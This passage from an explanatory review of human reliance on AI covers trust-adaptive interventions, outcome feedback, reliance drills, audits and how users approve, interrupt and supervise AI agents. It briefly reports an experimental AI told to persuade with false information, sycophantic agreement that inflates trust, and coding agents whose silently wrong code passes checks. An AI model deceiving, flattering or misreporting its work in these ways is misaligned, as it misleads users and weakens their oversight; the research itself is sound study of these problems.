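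*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar trade-off on 122 questions where an AI had low confidence. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right but did not clearly change on those it got wrong. People who instead answered smaller parts of each question, without seeing the AI's answers, showed no such gap between the two kinds of question. But they scored 25.1 points lower than the first group on the questions the AI got right, so this method avoided over-reliance but lost the benefit of the AI's help.

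### Matching the step to the user's trust

All these designs interrupt careful and careless users alike. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried to intervene only when a user's trust was very high or very low. The AI gave reasons why it might be wrong or made the user pause when trust was high, and gave reasons for its answer when trust was low.

For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. That rating determined what the AI would do on the next problem, so the system did not have to estimate their trust.

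The researchers ran the experiment with science questions and with medical diagnoses. Graduates answered two-option science questions and were right 67% of the time on their own. Some graduates worked with an AI whose confidence matched its accuracy, and others with an overconfident one. Doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients and were right 74% of the time on their own. Each group of graduates had 30 people, and each group of doctors had 20.

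When the doctors initially disagreed with the AI and there was no intervention, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The next table gives the range of results across the two science experiments and the one with doctors, compared with an AI that never adapted.

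| Trust before the problem | What the AI added | Effect on reliance | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or lower | Reasons for its answer | Under-reliance fell by 13% to 31% | 10% to 19% |
| Above 8 | Reasons it might be wrong | Over-reliance fell by 10% to 23% | 8% to 20% |

An AI that gave both reasons for its answer and reasons to doubt it produced the best overall accuracy for the doctors and in the one science experiment that tested the combination. Timing seems to have mattered. The doctors became less accurate when the AI always gave reasons for its answer. When it always gave reasons for doubt, the benefits shrank, perhaps because people stopped reading those reasons closely.

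Srinivasan and Thomason tested pauses only on science questions. Making people wait 10 seconds after they saw the AI's answer reduced errors of reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, showing "AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the answer did not help. The message was false because the AI did no extra thinking, so a product that used it would mislead its users.

The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1, on science questions. With the adaptive version, over-reliance at high trust was 42.4%, compared with 56.4% without it, and under-reliance at low trust was 44.4%, compared with 65.1%.

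These comparisons are weaker evidence than ordinary randomised ones. They cover only the moments when people reported high or low trust, and an earlier explanation may have changed who reported it. The people compared could therefore have differed in other ways.

A bigger obstacle for a product is finding out how much the user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to infer trust from the record of answers and outcomes. None scored above 0.5 on a scale where 1 means finding every moment of high or low trust without a false alarm. Asking users to rate their trust after every answer would work, but it adds a step. Real users also seldom learn immediately whether an answer was correct. High trust isn't always a problem, since a rating of 9 out of 10 may be reasonable for a system that is right 97% of the time.

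### Deciding whether to add a step

The earlier calculation of when checking pays also works for a forcing step, with *p* still the chance of an AI error and *L* the loss if it gets through. Let *g* be the extra share of errors that users correct because of the step. The step also has costs. Let *u* be the extra share of right answers that users lose, *M* the loss from each, and *t* the cost of the time. The step is worthwhile when

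*p × g × L > (1 − p) × u × M + t*

In the meal experiment, *g* was 0.19 (the rise from 8% to 27%) and *u* was about 0.05. If both kinds of mistake did equal harm and the extra time didn't matter, forcing would be worthwhile only when the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that was wrong 3% of the time, it would lower accuracy by about four percentage points. But if a missed error did 10 times as much harm as a lost right answer, forcing would be worthwhile at any error rate above about 2.6%. The decision therefore depends heavily on how much harm each kind of mistake does, though these figures use a rough estimate of *u* and assume that people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI.

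A team could make the decision in this order:

1. Estimate how often the AI is wrong on each kind of request, and what an error costs. If errors are rare and cheap, leave the step out.
2. Find out whether users can spot the AI's errors, with the same quick test as for a proposed explanation. If they can't, *g* is close to zero and a step would mostly waste their time. They need a better source, or a colleague who knows the subject.
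3. If errors are costly and users can detect them, add the step only where errors are most likely. Spillner and colleagues suggest asking for a first answer only when the AI's confidence is low, which requires a confidence signal that separates right answers from wrong ones.
4. Choose a step that suits the output. A doctor can name a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while someone who has requested a long report can more easily question the assumptions in its plan.
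5. Test the new design against the plain one, and look for under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

A step that makes the user think first is well suited to a pharmacist checking a dose against a patient's record, because a mistake could be serious and the record may reveal it, but poorly suited to someone asking a chatbot to reword a friendly email. The hardest case is a serious error that the user can't detect, such as a flaw in a contract written under unfamiliar law. A pause may make that user feel more careful without making the contract any safer.

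### Signs that a step is failing

Some users will click through the step without thinking, as they may with an agent's requests for approval. They might enter the same first answer every time, or reply faster than anyone could read the question. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. A product team can't exclude its careless users, so it should check whether first answers are better than guesses. If they aren't, the step is slowing users down without making them think.

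If a product makes users think before it shows them the AI's answer, some will abandon it or take the same question to a chatbot that answers immediately. Experiments with paid participants can hardly detect this, because participants must finish to be paid. A team needs to compare how many users complete their tasks with and without the thinking step, and how many come back the following week. Otherwise over-reliance might appear to fall only because the users most likely to over-rely have left.

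Users may also reject good advice, as some did in Bo and colleagues' study when the AI withheld its final answer. This failure is easy to miss because it looks like caution. In He and colleagues' experiment, people who judged each step and rated the extracts agreed with the AI least often but were the least accurate.

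## Giving users feedback on when the AI was right

If a quiz-writer uses a chatbot's answer, such as "Johnny Cash", and nobody in the pub objects, the quiz-writer will trust the chatbot slightly more, even if the answer was wrong. Making users think before they accept an answer doesn't prevent this, because they can think hard, accept a wrong answer and never find out. Trust can follow a system's performance only if users learn whether its answers were right.

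### How trust follows outcomes

A simple rule shows why. Suppose a user's trust is the chance they give the AI of being right, from 0 to 1. After each answer, trust moves part of the way towards what the user saw:

*new trust = old trust + a × (outcome − old trust)*

The outcome is 1 if the answer seemed right and 0 if it seemed wrong, and *a* sets how fast the user learns. The rule is an illustration, and real people won't follow it exactly. If a user with trust of 0.90 and an *a* of 0.2 notices an error, trust falls to 0.72. One correct answer then raises it to 0.776, and it takes five in a row to pass 0.90 again. If the user misses the error, the answer counts as a success and trust rises to 0.92.

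More experience with an AI doesn't correct a user's trust if they keep missing its errors. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a user who notices every error ends up with trust of about 0.80, which matches the AI's actual accuracy. A user who notices only a quarter of the errors ends up at about 0.95, however long they use the system.

Researchers can estimate how people's trust changes from the choices they make. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) did so with people who used AI advice to detect deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI). In the study's computational model, trust changed with people's expectations of the AI's ability and affected how willing they were to agree with it. The advice improved detection, but it made no difference whether people saw it straight away or after making their own first judgement.

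### What feedback changes

In Study 3 of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave tested feedback together with pay. All 450 participants could consult a chatbot that was sometimes wrong, except on one problem they had to solve alone. The researchers randomly chose 238 people to earn 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and to learn immediately whether each answer was right. The other 212 got neither these rewards nor feedback.

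| | Neither | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's faulty advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed its correct advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved the unaided problem | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Frequent users' accuracy when the chatbot was right | 77.2% | 84.8% |
| Frequent users' accuracy when it was wrong | 26.8% | 40.6% |

People given pay and feedback rejected more faulty advice and followed slightly more correct advice, so they hadn't simply become warier of the chatbot. But those who consulted it at least twice still did 44 percentage points better when it was right than when it was wrong. Without pay and feedback, the gap was about 50 points.

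The study can't separate the effect of pay from that of feedback, because everyone got both or neither. Accuracy rose by about 22 points on the problem people solved without the chatbot, where knowing more about the chatbot couldn't have helped. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from trying harder, although stakes without feedback helped only a little in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz. Adding one group with only pay and another with only feedback would help separate the two effects.

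Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback without extra pay. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then got an AI's advice on five of them. Some students discussed the questions with the AI, while others saw only a one-line hint. On the first four questions, the AI argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. About half the students, chosen at random, learned the correct answer after each question. The fifth was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer.

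| Switched to the AI's wrong answer on the fifth question | AI right on the first four | AI wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

When students were told whether the AI had been right, those who talked to it were far less likely to follow it if it had been wrong every time. Without that feedback, the AI's record had no detectable effect on whether students followed it.

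But every figure in the table is a rate of over-reliance, since the AI was always wrong on the fifth question. Among students who talked to an AI with a perfect record until then, feedback was associated with more over-reliance (67%, compared with 38% without it). Switching to the AI's answer was sensible by a strategy-graded standard, because the AI had already contradicted two answers these students felt sure of, and feedback had shown both times that it was right. In Guo and colleagues' terms, feedback had changed the students' reliance level without helping them spot the one wrong answer.

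Jones and colleagues had also told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to give false information. Few real systems are always right or always wrong, and less extreme records are harder to tell apart. Jones and colleagues' first experiment gave everyone feedback and ended with a question that people felt unsure about. People adopted the AI's answer 95% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions and 80% of the time if it had been right on two, a difference that could have been due to chance.

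People also seem to start with a lot of trust in AI. In the fourth experiment, when an AI disagreed with people on the first question, they switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. After the AI had been right four times, they switched 90% of the time, which was not clearly higher. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly lose trust after errors rather than gain it after successes, but another comparison in the same experiment suggested that a good record raises trust somewhat.

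But feedback doesn't always make people more cautious. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people who learned the outcomes moved their estimates further towards the AI's advice. Feedback had a larger and more reliable effect than showing people how the model worked. A team that adds feedback to reduce over-reliance should check whether users have started to follow the AI more.

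### Learning how often and learning where

Users need to know where a system fails as well as how often. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, studied both in a preregistered experiment with 577 people. Participants watched an AI tool attempt 10 diagrams, from a chain of three boxes to larger ones with forks. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants predicted each result before seeing it, and at the end saw a summary of how often the tool had failed.

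They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. A successful diagram earned 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and participants paid it and used the tool only if they had bid at least that much. This gives people a reason to bid what they think the chance is worth. The researchers withheld the results of this round until the end so people couldn't keep learning.

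| Errors seen in 10 attempts | Average bid | Value of a try if the same success rate continued |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

When people saw more errors, their average bid fell by only 6 cents, although the value of a try fell by 20 cents if the record is taken at face value. People may have doubted they could write instructions as good as those in the demonstration, which would explain why they bid so little after seeing only one error.

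People bid an average of 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could have been due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more, because they make a tool seem less predictable. They suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of errors if they can see it clearly, as they accept a calculator that can't write a sentence. In an exploratory analysis, though, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

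Unlike a chatbot's factual errors, the diagram errors in the experiment were easy to recognise and followed a rule that anyone could notice. The average bids also can't show whether people learned to avoid the particular diagrams the tool had got wrong.

### After an error in everyday use

Outside experiments, people have to discover errors for themselves. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. Of the 187 who used such models, 68% said they had come across a hallucination, 18% said they hadn't, and 14% weren't sure.

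When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% of participants reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one. Some of those who reported no change had been sceptical from the start, and others may never have noticed an error. One participant wrote that they hadn't noticed any hallucinations but couldn't rule them out, which fits the updating rule's case of an unnoticed error. At least two people seem to have lost trust only when the survey showed them an example. One of them had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and now wondered whether to stop using it.

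Many participants also adjusted their trust to the stakes. One trusted the model completely when a mistake would be acceptable, but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct. The stakes don't change how likely the model is to be right, so this participant was probably describing a willingness to rely on it.

In all, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% sometimes and 11% never. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), a larger US survey of 1,503 people, also found that many respondents reported checking, for example against other websites. Both surveys rely on self-reports, which may overstate how much people check. Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants said they always verified answers but also admitted accepting the model's summaries uncritically. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most people never opened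 a source link.

Honeycutt and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* that when a task had objectively correct answers, people who gave a system feedback trusted it less and thought it less accurate, even if their feedback had improved it. Someone who spends the day looking for errors may remember them better than the correct answers. Asking users to correct mistakes should make them notice more, but the product would also need to show them whether it had improved.

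### When feedback comes late, in part or not at all

Jones and colleagues point out that prompt, clear feedback is probably the exception. It may take years to find out whether advice about investments or diet was right. By then the user will have made many other decisions trusting the AI just as much, and the company may have replaced the model. Feedback can also be ambiguous. An applicant who used a chatbot to write a cover letter and didn't get the job can't tell whether the letter, the competition or the interviewer was the reason.

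People sometimes never find out whether the AI was right, so they have to judge it by other signs, most readily whether it agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people give agreement more weight when they feel sure of their own answer. If you are certain, you conclude that an adviser who contradicts you is wrong, and you trust them less next time. The disagreement should matter less if you were only guessing.

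In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots and then heard from one of four virtual advisers. Even people who got no feedback valued the more accurate advisers. Without feedback, people can still judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. If a user is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent of the AI's, they will agree with an AI that is right 90% of the time on 66% of questions (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), and with one that is right 60% of the time on only 54%. A user who treated agreement as accuracy would underestimate the better AI but still rank it above the worse one.

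The method fails when the user and the AI make the same mistakes. An AI that is right 70% of the time but shares all the user's errors will agree with the user on every question, so it will seem better than the one that is right 90% of the time. Sycophancy creates the same problem, because a chatbot that adapts to the user's opinion will agree more often without being right more often. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people trusted an AI's ability more when it took their side.

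Jones and colleagues designed their experiments so that people couldn't judge the AI's accuracy from how often it agreed with them. People had been wrong on exactly two of the first four questions, and the AI agreed with them on exactly two. The results may therefore understate how much people can learn about an AI's accuracy without feedback when they know the subject well. Even so, some people seem to have had suspicions they didn't act on. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, people rated the AI that was always wrong as making more errors than the one that was always right (4.0 out of 7, compared with 3.0). On the last question, they followed the two AIs' advice about equally often (89% and 90%).

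For some decisions, nobody could say which advice was correct, even years later. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes trust calibration for assuming that someone can judge this and for treating the user's goals as fixed. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to change careers may only work out what they want while discussing it. A product can still give feedback on the facts in that conversation, such as how long a training course takes, but it shouldn't present this feedback as a score for the advice.

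### Test items with known answers

A team can give users feedback on the AI's accuracy by including questions to which it already knows the answers. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose planting mistakes in an AI's output and recording whether users catch them. They compare these drills with the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. In one example, a doctor alters a language model's diagnoses and asks medical students to report any errors. Students who miss one learn about it immediately. The paper is a proposal, so it doesn't show that drills reduce over-reliance.

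Drills, in which the team plants errors in the AI's answers, can make users think the AI is worse than it is. If the AI is wrong 3% of the time and the team plants errors in 5% of its answers, users will see errors in about 8%. If a drill includes only wrong answers, a user who rejects every answer gets a perfect score, so the team needs to score correct answers too. Planted errors may also differ from real ones, so a user who learns to spot an altered drug dose may still miss an omission.

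The opposite mistake is to begin with a run of successes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists. The first 10 mammograms came with correct suggestions, supposedly from an AI, to make the system seem credible. The suggestions were wrong on 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Everyone saw the 10 correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed to the later errors.

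The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that early interactions with a system strongly shape later behaviour. The updating rule doesn't capture this, because with an *a* of 0.2, an outcome keeps only about 1% of its original influence after 20 more outcomes. First impressions may last longer in practice because people who trust a system early on stop checking it, and so see few of the errors that would change their minds. An introduction to a new product should therefore include some of its typical mistakes.

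Planting errors in real work can also do harm. Hunter and colleagues suggest that managers avoid running drills during emergencies, stop a drill before anyone acts on the mistake, and use a separate training environment when the risks of drills in real work are too high, as in the control of nuclear weapons. Staff may become anxious about being tricked, reject good advice, or switch to an AI that their employer doesn't monitor. Explaining the drill afterwards may reduce these problems.

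### Audits after the fact

An audit reviews real decisions after their outcomes are known, so it needs no planted errors. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Auditors can then measure reliance as in experiments where people answer before and after seeing the advice.

Audits of an AI's accuracy are misleading when outcomes are known for only some decisions. Suppose an AI recommends 20 of 100 job applicants, the company hires them, and 18 do well. The AI seems to be right 90% of the time, but nobody knows how many of the 80 rejected applicants would also have done well. A hospital has the same problem if it biopsies only the patients the AI flags. An audit needs to include a random sample of the other cases, checked by a second test or an independent expert.

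Results may also not apply to every user. The thyroid review describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an AI's help. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, which affects the image the AI receives. Five patients is a very small sample, but a chatbot's accuracy could similarly depend on how people phrase their questions. An audit done with expert users might then overstate the AI's accuracy for novices.

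### Accuracy records by task type

A team can turn audit and test results into a record that users see before they decide, such as "right on 92% of questions about dates". An overall accuracy figure isn't enough. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still have pockets of high error that users can't easily find.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested a more specific record of an AI's accuracy with 272 people, who predicted whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. Some worked alone, and the rest saw the predictions of an AI that was right 80% of the time. Of those who saw the predictions, one group also saw how accurate the AI was for similar individuals, and the other groups saw its confidence, its overall accuracy or nothing more. Everyone learned after each decision whether they had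 been right, so the experiment tested what a record adds to feedback.

Both the AI's record on similar individuals and its confidence figure helped people judge when to follow it, and the record seemed slightly better. But the researchers had chosen cases in which half of the AI's eight errors had a high confidence figure. They had also trained a second model to sort individuals by how likely the AI was to be wrong about them, and it told the AI's errors from its correct predictions with only 66% accuracy. A record by task type is less useful if its categories are too broad. "Questions about music" might combine questions about famous songs, which a chatbot usually answers correctly, with questions about singers' birthplaces, which it often gets wrong.

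Narrower categories solve this problem but leave fewer answers in each, and a short run without errors is weak evidence of reliability. The interface should therefore show "no errors in 20 answers" instead of "100% accurate". It should also show the date and model version, because an update can make the model more or less accurate than its old record.

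## Dividing control between the user and the AI

A record of where a chatbot goes wrong can help a quiz-writer decide which jobs to hand over. Suppose the quiz-writer asks an agent to organise the whole evening, which means picking a pub and a date, writing the questions, preparing the answer sheet, paying the deposit and emailing the teams. The agent now makes dozens of small choices instead of giving a single answer that the quiz-writer can accept or reject. Some choices, such as the payment, take effect before the quiz-writer has seen any finished work. Designers have to decide which choices the user makes and how the user can step in on the rest.

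### Levels of automation and mixed initiative

Engineers first asked how much of a job to automate. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for people operating undersea vehicles remotely. At level 1, the human does everything, and at level 10, the computer decides and acts without regard to the human. At level 5, the computer suggests an action and carries it out only if the human approves. At level 6, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. If the human isn't paying attention, the computer therefore does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

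In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They argued that each stage can have its own level of automation, so a single level can't describe a whole system. An agent might search for pubs on its own but need the user's approval to pay one.

In mixed initiative, which Horvitz set out in 1999, the user and the system can each take the lead at different points in the work. Horvitz's example was a program that read a user's email and could add meetings to the calendar. It estimated how likely the user was to want this, then did nothing if the chance was low, asked if it was moderate, and acted if it was high. Asking interrupts people, so the best moment to ask depends on what they are doing.

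Newer scales describe the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, has five levels, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to grade the risk of agents inside companies. Each level corresponds roughly to an interface that people use now.

| User's role | Division of control | Typical interface |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs every action | Inline suggestions that complete a line of code |
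| Collaborator | User and agent plan and act together | A plan that both can edit |
| Consultant | The agent leads but asks for knowledge and preferences | Clarifying questions |
| Approver | The agent asks only in specified risky situations | A request for permission before a payment |
| Observer | The agent acts alone while the user monitors it | A running log, often with a stop button |

People often play several of these roles in one job. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that software developers set limits before an agent starts, plan with it, watch it work and review the result.

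### One task, step by step

For the quiz, a sensible division of control might look like this.

| Step | Proposes | Decides | Acts | Can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the work | Agent | User, after editing | Nobody yet | User, at no cost |
| Pick a pub and date | Agent, with three options | User | Agent | User, until the agent pays |
| Write the questions | Agent | Agent | Agent | User, until the quiz starts |
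| Prepare the answer sheet | Agent | Agent | Agent | User, until the quiz starts |
| Pay the deposit | Agent | User | Agent | Only the pub, by refunding it |
| Email the teams | Agent | User | Agent | Nobody, though the user can send a correction |

Who should decide depends largely on the last column. The agent can write questions without asking because the quiz-writer can still change them, although Johnny Cash will stay in the quiz if nobody reads it. The agent needs to ask before making the payment or sending the emails.

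An AI agent that asks for approval only before irreversible actions would rarely interrupt people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible. The figure is rough because Claude classified the actions with little information about the systems around them.

### Editing the plan and correcting the steps

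*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how much users gain from taking part in an AI agent's work. The study randomly assigned 248 people to four groups. One could edit the agent's plan before the agent started, another could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent worked, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. Everyone had the same six simulated tasks. The agent used GPT-3.5, now an old model, and three of its six plans were flawed.

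| Correct results | Neither | Steps only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set an alarm (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (good plan, poor execution) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Overall, the groups did not differ clearly. Taking part helped when it let people fix a particular error. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one, and people could fix this only by editing the plan. In the Japan task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people could fix this only while the agent carried out the plan. The alarm plan needed no changes, and some people made it worse by editing it. A stronger model would write more good plans, so this risk may matter more now.

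Editing the plan didn't help people judge it, either. On the three tasks with flawed plans, people's trust matched the plan's quality only 3% to 27% of the time, depending on the task and group. These figures somewhat understate people's judgment, because a flawed plan could still work. With the flawed credit card plan, the agent got the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, but He and colleagues still counted trust in that plan as a mistake. Taking part also made the work more demanding and did not clearly change how much people trusted the agent.

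### Approving and interrupting a running agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users for permission before running commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe and someone who read every one might approve nearly as many.

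A test in which approval is known to be wrong is more informative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Unlike cognitive forcing, an approval request doesn't necessarily make people think before they respond.

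Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automatic check. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of their own. People who got through 50 requests may have been fast clickers from the start, which would explain part of the decline. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

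Many users stop approving actions one by one. In Anthropic's earlier analysis, newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in.

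That is plausible, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean more oversight, because someone who approves each action can redirect the agent at the next request without interrupting. The data also can't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

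The agent also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%) and less often to get approval (11%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This roughly fits Horvitz's rule if complex tasks leave more doubt about what the user wants.

### Why supervisors miss errors

People supervising an AI can miss errors even when they have time to look. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed an automatic check in two. In the other two, it passed the check but contained a silent error. The researchers had told participants that passing the check didn't guarantee correct code.

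Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). When they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed it (62%, compared with 43%), presumably reading and thinking. A product that measured oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes would therefore miss much of it.

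In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. A visible failure might make people more careful for a while, but fading alertness alone can't easily explain a fall to 9%. The study had two rounds of three tasks, and participants fixed the silent error 39% of the time when it came before that round's visible failure. Chance may have made the drop look larger than it was, since the 11 tasks came from only six people.

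People are especially tempted to stop reviewing an AI's work once it passes a check. Dhanorkar found developers treating test results as guarantees that an agent's code was correct, partly because the code was hard to review.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make it easier to review the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots. In their first study, 12 people asked it how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of the users noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

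The researchers then compared two ways of summarising the agent's work. People correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The formats were tested on different tasks, so they may not explain the whole difference. But people's explanations suggest why the flowchart may have helped less. Several accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable, even though an agent can take sensible steps to find the aquarium's prices and still read the wrong one.

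In a final study of 12 people, a new interface based on the checklist helped participants find errors faster. It did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The study could have been too small to detect a moderate improvement in accuracy, but the extra confidence is a reason not to judge such a display by how users feel about it.

### When the AI takes the lead

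An assistant can also offer help without being asked. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers for five days of ordinary work with an assistant that offered to improve their code. It made 229 offers at three kinds of moment.

| When the assistant offered help | Developer opened the suggestion |
|---|---|
| After the developer committed code (recorded a finished change) | 52% |
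| After the developer gave the AI an unclear request | 46% |
| After the developer declined an AI edit | 31% |

Developers actively dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a declined edit. This pattern supports Horvitz's point about timing, since people who have just finished a piece of work are easier to interrupt. But opening a suggestion doesn't show that it was good, and only 27% of developers rated the suggestions reliable.

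Developers took an average of 45 seconds to accept or copy suggested code in chats the assistant had started, compared with 101 seconds in chats they had started themselves. Kuo and colleagues see the shorter time as a sign of efficiency, but it could also mean that developers checked the code less. The chats developers started may also have been about harder problems.

Asking clarifying questions is a more polite way for an AI to take the lead, and is meant to prevent mistakes. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how these questions affect users. Each of 180 people considered three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Each decision came with three fixed requirements. For the lock, one was that someone install it within a week.

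For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about preferences that the instructions left open. For example, it asked whether they wanted to install the lock themselves or have someone else do it, and gave a benefit and a drawback of each option. It then made a recommendation that matched their answers. The other half got a recommendation immediately, based on randomly chosen preferences. Two of each person's three recommendations broke a requirement. For instance, a lock might suit someone who wanted to install it themselves but take two weeks to arrive.

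| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The questions made people more satisfied, but did not clearly change their general trust in the assistant or how demanding they found the evaluation. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the recommendations fitted people's preferences better. Preference-based requests for changes fell from 19% of cases to 11%. But people also accepted more of the faulty recommendations. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the questions raised the reliance level without clearly helping people tell correct recommendations from faulty ones.

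People who had answered the assistant's questions were more likely to accept a recommendation containing an error when the error concerned a topic the questions covered (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). Among people who got no questions, 39% accepted the recommendation, so most of the added over-reliance was on the topics the questions covered. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question about installation makes the whole topic feel settled, including the deadline, which the question didn't address. A paragraph may also look right to people because it follows their own choice, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

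Without the questions, the system would go back to guessing what users want. Zheng and colleagues instead propose that it show which requirements it has checked and run extra checks on the topics it has asked about. For example, the assistant could show the lock's delivery date beside the deadline.

### Trust as a sense of control

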